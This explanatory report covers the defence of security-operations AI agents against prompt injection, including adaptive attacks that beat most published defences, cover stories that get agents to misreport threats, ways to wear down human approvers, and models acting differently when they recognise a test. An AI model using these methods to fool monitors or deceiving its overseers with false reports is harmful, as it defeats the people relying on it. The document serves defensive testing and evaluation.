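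An attacker who completely controls the reader can now choose only one of 24 answers. The company can work out the worst result of each answer before deploying the system.

| What the attacker wants | Original agent | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open the firewall | Possible | Not on the menu |
| Block an innocent user | Any address the attacker can name | Only an address the attacker can send from, for an hour |
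| Disguise an attack as harmless | Possible | Still possible |

The company gives up some automation in return. If a faulty rule blocks real customers, the new agent can only open a ticket, and the customers must wait for someone to read it.

### What still gets through

The attacker can still make the reader label an attack as a harmless scan. The program would then do nothing, even though every component worked correctly. The mislabeling does little harm here because the firewall has already blocked the request. In email triage, the same false answer could close the only alert about an intrusion.

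The false answer can also lead the agent to block innocent users. An attacker on a university network could send obvious attacks from an address that thousands of students share, and the agent would block all of them for an hour. Requiring a high count of blocked requests wouldn't prevent this, since the attacker could easily send enough to reach it. The time limit and the list of protected addresses keep the damage small.

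Tests by Aljumaily and colleagues found the same weakness. Every attack that got past the request-based permissions came from one task, in which the agent had to write a status report about pressure in an industrial system. The agent had permission to write the report, and the attacker made it write something false. For the larger model, the 8% in the table corresponds to all 12 attacks on that task. An attacker could likewise make a defensive agent falsely report that it found no threat.

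Some tasks also require the agent to take instructions from a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently designed systems left much the same cases unsolved, including one in which a user asks the agent to make a payment specified in a document. If an attacker wrote the document, no label can separate the document's legitimate influence from the attacker's. A SOC would face this problem if it told an agent to apply whatever fixes a security advisory recommended.

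*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines security by comparing an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if an injection can't reveal more of the user's data than the imaginary agent's normal work would. A cover story could fool even the imaginary agent, so containment has to be combined with checks against evidence the attacker couldn't have written.

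### When a person should approve

Human approval is an unreliable last defence because people get tired and often can't judge what they are approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that users would have to confirm many computer commands that make no sense to them. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, most testers let a dangerous command through. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cautions in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that requests people click through without reading may create an "illusion of oversight".

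Repeated requests make it more likely that a reviewer will approve a harmful one. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and judges each one independently, an attacker-controlled agent that makes ten harmful requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a similar reviewer who also became less careful when tired or flooded with requests. When the reviewer's approval was the only protection, an agent under the attacker's full control always got a severe action approved. Automatically refusing every request after the first in a task cut this to 17.3% of attacks. The reviewer's error rates were invented, so these percentages don't predict how real analysts would perform. Still, a limit on requests is easy to add and should help in any SOC.

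In the simulation, approval was more useful when software had already ruled out severe actions and people checked the minor ones that followed untrusted text. These checks reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale, but required 0.57 approvals per harmless task. At that rate, a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day would need 570 approvals a day. The real number could be higher, because the simulation assumed only 40% of harmless tasks involved untrusted text, and a triage agent reads such text almost all the time.

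Approval also takes time, and an intruder as fast as the CyberStrikeAI attackers could reach sensitive data before anyone answers. An agent can therefore reasonably be allowed to take brief, reversible steps against an intruder and have a person review them afterwards. A person should approve in advance any action that is hard to reverse, affects an essential service or weakens a defence.

The reviewer should see the exact change and the company's own records before reading the agent's explanation. That explanation can be persuasive even when it is false, as it was with the deceived IT repair agents.

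### AI Now's argument against defensive agents

The AI Now Institute published a broader argument alongside Friendly Fire. It advises organisations not to use AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Language models can't distinguish untrusted data from instructions, and this weakness comes from how they work, so better training won't remove it.
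2. An attacker can probably compromise any agent that reads untrusted data. This is dangerous if the agent can run code, reach important systems or influence security decisions.
3. Limiting the agent's autonomy reduces the number of ways to attack it but is unlikely to solve the problem completely.
4. Human oversight won't make up the difference, because people under time pressure trust automated advice and grow tired of approval requests.

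The NCSC agrees with AI Now that models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, and the evidence on approval supports AI Now's doubts about human oversight.

The main disagreement is over how much a restrictive design can achieve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that a system can remain secure even when its model is vulnerable, because the protection lies in software that the attacker's text can't change. The permission tests support this argument, since the software refused most of the harmful actions that the deceived models proposed. AI Now is right that some risk remains. But a blanket ban treats an agent that can only impose a one-hour block the same as one that can run any command, even though the two carry very different risks.

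AI Now's strongest point is about agents whose output informs security decisions, because restricting an agent's tools doesn't stop it from making a false report. Whether this risk rules out an agent depends on what would happen without it. If a SOC has too few analysts to read its low-priority alerts, an agent that moves some of them up the queue can help even if attackers sometimes fool it. But if the agent closes alerts that a person would otherwise have read, a false report makes the organisation less safe.

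AI Now's advice is sound for systems where one wrong action could kill someone, unless the agent has no way to take that action. In other cases it is too broad. David C gives a better version of the advice, saying that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the risk that remains after careful design.

### Government guidance

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security methods mature.

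The guidance gives an invented example in which a company grants an agent wide permissions so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. To prevent this, the guidance recommends running agents where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For privileged actions, the agent should receive temporary credentials only when it needs them.

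The guidance also suggests having several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Joint approval offers less protection if all the agents read the same hostile text, because one convincing lie could persuade them all. A program that consults the company's own records would be a more independent check.

Taken literally, the limit to non-sensitive tasks would exclude most agents in a SOC, since even a read-only triage agent has access to internal logs. In separate advice for security leaders, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) accepts that AI can significantly improve defence, but warns about excessive access, reliance on untrusted inputs and automated actions without safeguards. The agency spoke more favourably of defensive agents in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption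 of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that the agency saw such agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and recommended starting with lower-risk uses, then adding permissions as confidence grows. Neither the July advice nor the joint guidance sets a test that an agent must pass to receive more permissions.

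## Testing whether a defensive agent holds up

An organisation that wants to give an agent more permissions as its confidence grows needs a test that justifies the confidence. Counting how many past attacks the agent catches isn't enough, because attackers will study the agent and change their methods. The same is true of any monitor, meaning a model or program that reads another party's behaviour and flags or blocks it. A sound test has six steps:

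1. Decide which harm the agent must prevent.
2. Collect hostile and ordinary items like those the agent will meet.
3. Run known attacks.
4. Let an attacker adapt to the defence.
5. Count missed attacks and false alarms.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model or harness changes.

### Choosing the harm and the test items

The claim that an agent "resists manipulation" is too vague to test. For an agent that triages reported emails, a team could count how often it closes a report about a fraudulent email without showing it to a person. The team should count separately how often the agent forwards someone's messages to an outsider, because a design that prevents such forwarding may not stop the agent from wrongly closing reports. The team should also set the pass mark before it sees any results.

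A program should decide whether the harm occurred, for example by checking which reports the agent closed. A language model is a riskier judge because text that fools the agent may fool the judge too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that such judges can be unreliable, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor, uses fixed rules to verify whether attacks worked on agents doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

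The ordinary items should include difficult ones, such as a genuine administrator's note clearing a false alarm or a security newsletter that quotes an injection. With only easy items, the team would underestimate how often the agent raises false alarms. The team should also withhold some attacks from the people who tune the agent. If one criminal group sent 500 nearly identical emails, the team should withhold all of them or none, or the test will partly measure whether the agent recognises wording that its developers have already seen.

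The team can then run published attacks against the real agent. A simulation is a poor substitute. In one case, a simulated analyst mispredicted gpt-4o-mini's behaviour. Published attacks quickly expose a weak agent, but a good score against them is little evidence that the agent is robust, because developers may have trained the model on the same examples.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to beat it. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against such attackers. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

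Every attack repeated the same cycle. The attacker proposed texts, scored how close each came to success, kept the promising ones and used the results to propose better ones. One automated method was to calculate which changes to the text would move the model towards the attacker's goal. Another was to train a language model by rewarding it for better attacks, and a third was to use a language model to vary the best texts found so far. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they expected to work best.

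| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark which text to trust, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
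| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The other four defences also failed against adaptive attacks, though two of them were meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden answers rather than to stop prompt injection.

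Many of the texts that got past the detectors presented the harmful step as a normal part of the user's task rather than as an obvious command, much like the false diagnoses that misled IT repair agents. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many more harmless texts. Using several detectors together didn't stop the attacks either.

On a selected set of scenarios, the human competitors beat every one and the automated search beat 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as beaten if any one of them succeeded. Still, a team shouldn't rely on an automated attacker alone. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the people who build a defence should first try to break it by hand, since the builders are well placed to know its weak points.

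The attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked detectors they could see the confidence score after each attempt. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all, so the results don't show how much effort a criminal would need. Someone attacking a SOC may learn only that their access still works, while a malware scanner or moderator that returns instant verdicts reveals much more. A team should therefore test its agent against an attacker who sees what real attackers could see and, because designs leak, also against one who knows the whole design.

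None of the 12 defences was a permission system like CaMeL. The study is strong evidence against relying on a model's training, its prompt or a text detector, but it doesn't show that strict limits on an agent's actions fail in the same way.

### Injection results from Anthropic

Developers publish system cards, which report how a model performed in tests around its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 cites Nasr and colleagues as a warning against fixed tests and gives results from both fixed and adaptive attacks.

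The fixed test comes from the security company Gray Swan, which worked with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, taken from public competitions. The chance that an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5. Among other developers' models, the best result was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic has since added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, which is probably why Opus 5's rate more than doubled.

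For the adaptive test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering. The last column shows the share when Anthropic's probes were also in use. These probes check the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

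| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 was the second most resistant model against the earlier attacker and the least resistant against the stronger one. A company that chose a model using the earlier results could have picked the wrong one. These results support the central argument of Nasr and colleagues with much newer models than they tested. They also show that you can't tell how hard a test is from the label "adaptive".

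Anthropic thinks the stronger attacker had an easier task than real attackers would, because it practised on the same scenarios it was then scored on. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setup, and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. This argument is reasonable for a private coding agent but weaker for a moderation agent or public scanner that strangers can query all day.

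The share of successful attempts also doesn't show how many tasks are vulnerable. The earlier attacker succeeded in only 2.7% of its attempts on Opus 5, but it broke 27 of the 40 scenarios at least once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would have broken more than 99% of them, so the successes must have clustered in scenarios that the model handled badly. A SOC should record results by task, because an attacker needs only one task that fails regularly.

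The agents resisted attacks much better when browsing the web. Red teamers made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which includes the probes. Without those safeguards, 2.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. The testers had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and didn't adapt them to the newer models. After attacks also failed throughout an earlier set of 129 scenarios, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. But in the later coding results, the stronger attacker broke all 40 scenarios on Opus 5, which is a good reason not to extend that conclusion to other kinds of work.

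### Injection results from OpenAI

OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find attacks, and reports how often its other models withstand them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct prompt injections and 3.77% of indirect ones (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01% of direct injections and 2.87% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

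If the two sets of tests are comparable, direct failures fell by about four-fifths, but indirect failures, which matter more to a defensive agent, fell by only about a quarter. TechRepublic notes that the earlier percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. They also can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, because the two companies used different attacks.

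### What these tests leave out for security work

Anthropic's injection scenarios cover coding, tool use, operating a computer and browsing. They don't test whether the model can tell if an alert or a file is malicious, so the results don't show how well it resists cover stories.

A defensive agent may also run on a different model from the one its owner chose. When a safety classifier detects risky cyber content in a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was among those. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the classifier had let those requests through, so their injections may have been milder.

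This matters more for a SOC than for most customers, because an agent that reads attack commands all day could trigger the switch often. The team should measure how often its own evidence triggers the switch, and test both models. A team that uses a verified account with looser filters should test through that account.

Anthropic's injection results also don't include the rate at which the probes flag harmless material. A safeguard that works well for office tasks could constantly interrupt security work, where injections are often quoted as evidence.

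A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 that looked for misaligned behaviour in general. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the auditors' tools indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. The 43% is not an estimate for injection tests, but the finding is a good reason to put some test items through the agent's normal queue, where they look like any other work.

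### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 emails a day, of which 0.1% are hostile. It catches 95% of the hostile emails and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| No alarm | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general:

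share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the base rate, *d* is the share of hostile items the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags.

Catching every hostile email would barely change the result, because there would still be 9,990 false alarms alongside the 1,000 real ones. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would make about 49% of the alarms real. But making a monitor less sensitive usually makes it miss more attacks, so a team should always report both error rates at the same setting.

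A test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless emails would hide the problem. With 1,000 of each, the same monitor would raise 950 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. The team can still use a balanced test to estimate *d* and *f*, but it must put the actual base rate into the formula.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to have a second monitor recheck every flagged email. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 903 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so 90% of alarms would be real. Missed attacks would rise from 50 to about 98. In practice the second monitor would probably remove fewer false alarms than this, since whatever led the first monitor to flag a harmless email may lead the second to flag it too.

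### Two monitors that make the same mistakes

A SOC can instead use a second monitor to catch more attacks, by raising an alarm if either monitor flags something. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If both miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%.

Most real pairs will fall somewhere in between. When both monitors have the same miss rate *m*, the share of attacks that both miss is:

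*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With *m* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.3, both monitors miss 3.7% of attacks. For the 1,000 hostile emails in the example above, that means 37 missed attacks a day, compared with 10 if the misses were independent and 100 if they always coincided.

Even the 10% upper limit applies only to the attacks used in the test. An adaptive attacker searches for text that gets past both monitors, which raises each monitor's miss rate and the overlap between their misses.

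Multiplying separate success rates can be misleading, as Anthropic's coding results show. Adding the probes cut the stronger attacker's success against Opus 5 by 80%, from 90.9% to 18.2%. If the probes had been equally effective with Sonnet 5, success would have fallen from 19.5% to about 4%. It fell only to 15.8%, probably because Sonnet 5 already resisted most of the attacks that the probes recognise, and the remaining attacks were hard for both the model and the probes to stop. A team should therefore test its monitors together and count the attacks that get past all of them.

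Choosing models from different developers may reduce the overlap, but those models can still be very similar. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all small language classifiers trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. Research on overseeing untrusted AI models has also found that the output a monitor reads can sway its judgment. Some of the checks should therefore not interpret language. Persuasive wording has no effect on a program that looks up an approval, verifies a file's signature or measures how much data left a server, although such a program has its own blind spots.

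### What a perfect score shows

A test with no failures can still leave a lot of doubt. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
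| 31 | 11% |
| 110 | 3.3% |
| 368 | 1.0% |
| 3,700 | 0.1% |

The basic version of The Gingerbread House had no break-ins in 31 valid runs against ARTEX on the original tasks, but the true break-in rate could still be about 11%.

Repeating the same scenario adds less information than trying a new one. The 720 failed injections against auto mode, for example, came from 72 scenarios. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the injection success rate would be about 0.5%. If repeats of a scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to 72 runs, and the limit would be 5%. The right figure lies between these.

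These limits also apply only to attacks like those in the test. However many attempts with old attacks fail, a new attack could still work every time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Watching the monitor in use

Once a monitor is running, the number of alarms is a poor guide to whether it still works. If the email monitor's catch rate fell from 95% to 50%, it would miss 450 more attacks a day, but the total number of alarms would fall by only about 4%. Normal changes in email traffic could easily hide such a small drop.

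Planted test cases quickly reveal when a monitor starts missing attacks. The team running the monitor mixes disarmed copies of known attacks into the normal queue and checks the verdicts. With 50 planted emails a day, a monitor that catches 95% should miss two or three. If its catch rate fell to 50%, it would miss about 25, and the team would notice within a day. The planted emails should point only to accounts and addresses that the company controls, so that no outsider is harmed if the agent acts on them.

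Planted cases can't reveal attacks that the team doesn't know about, so whenever the team discovers an intrusion by another route, such as a customer complaint, it should check what the monitor decided at the time. The team can then add each attack the monitor missed to the test set.

The team also needs an alarm for when the monitor fails to return a verdict. If 1,000,000 emails arrive and the monitor returns 999,400 verdicts, 600 emails have gone unexamined, perhaps because the model refused them or ran out of time. A separate program should compare the two counts, since a monitor that has stopped working can't be relied on to report its own failure.

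Sudden changes in verdicts should also trigger an alarm. Suppose a triage agent normally closes 60% of the alerts from one detection rule and today closes 95%. Attackers may have found wording that gets the agent to close alerts, the model may have changed, or routine maintenance may have set off a batch of harmless alerts. The harness can stop automatic closures for that rule until a person has reviewed a sample. This requires tracking each rule separately, because a change in one rule may hardly affect the overall average. The team should also compare current figures with those from several months ago, since a gradual decline may never trigger an alarm based on yesterday's results.

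### Repeating the test after each change

Models change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor ten weeks later. A team that adopts the new model can't assume that results from testing the old one still hold, or that a more capable model will be harder to deceive. In the coding test without probes, Sonnet 5 resisted the stronger attacker better than Opus 5 and both Fable models did.

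A change of settings can matter as much as a change of model. The stronger attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 40.3% of attempts when the model did not reason before answering, about twice as often as when it did. Opus 5 did slightly better without reasoning. Gray Swan also found that some results in Anthropic's earlier system cards were mislabeled. A default setting had changed, so the Claude 5 models were reasoning in runs meant to test them without it. A SOC could make the same mistake, so it should record the exact model, settings, prompt, tools and any fallback with every result.

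Running the full adaptive test after every small edit would take too long. The team can reasonably run the known attacks and ordinary items after any change, and save the adaptive test for changes to the model, its tools or its permissions. Before switching models, the team can also run the new model alongside the old one on live work, without letting the new one act. People then need to review only the cases where the two models' outputs differ, plus a small sample where they agree, since the same false information may have misled both.
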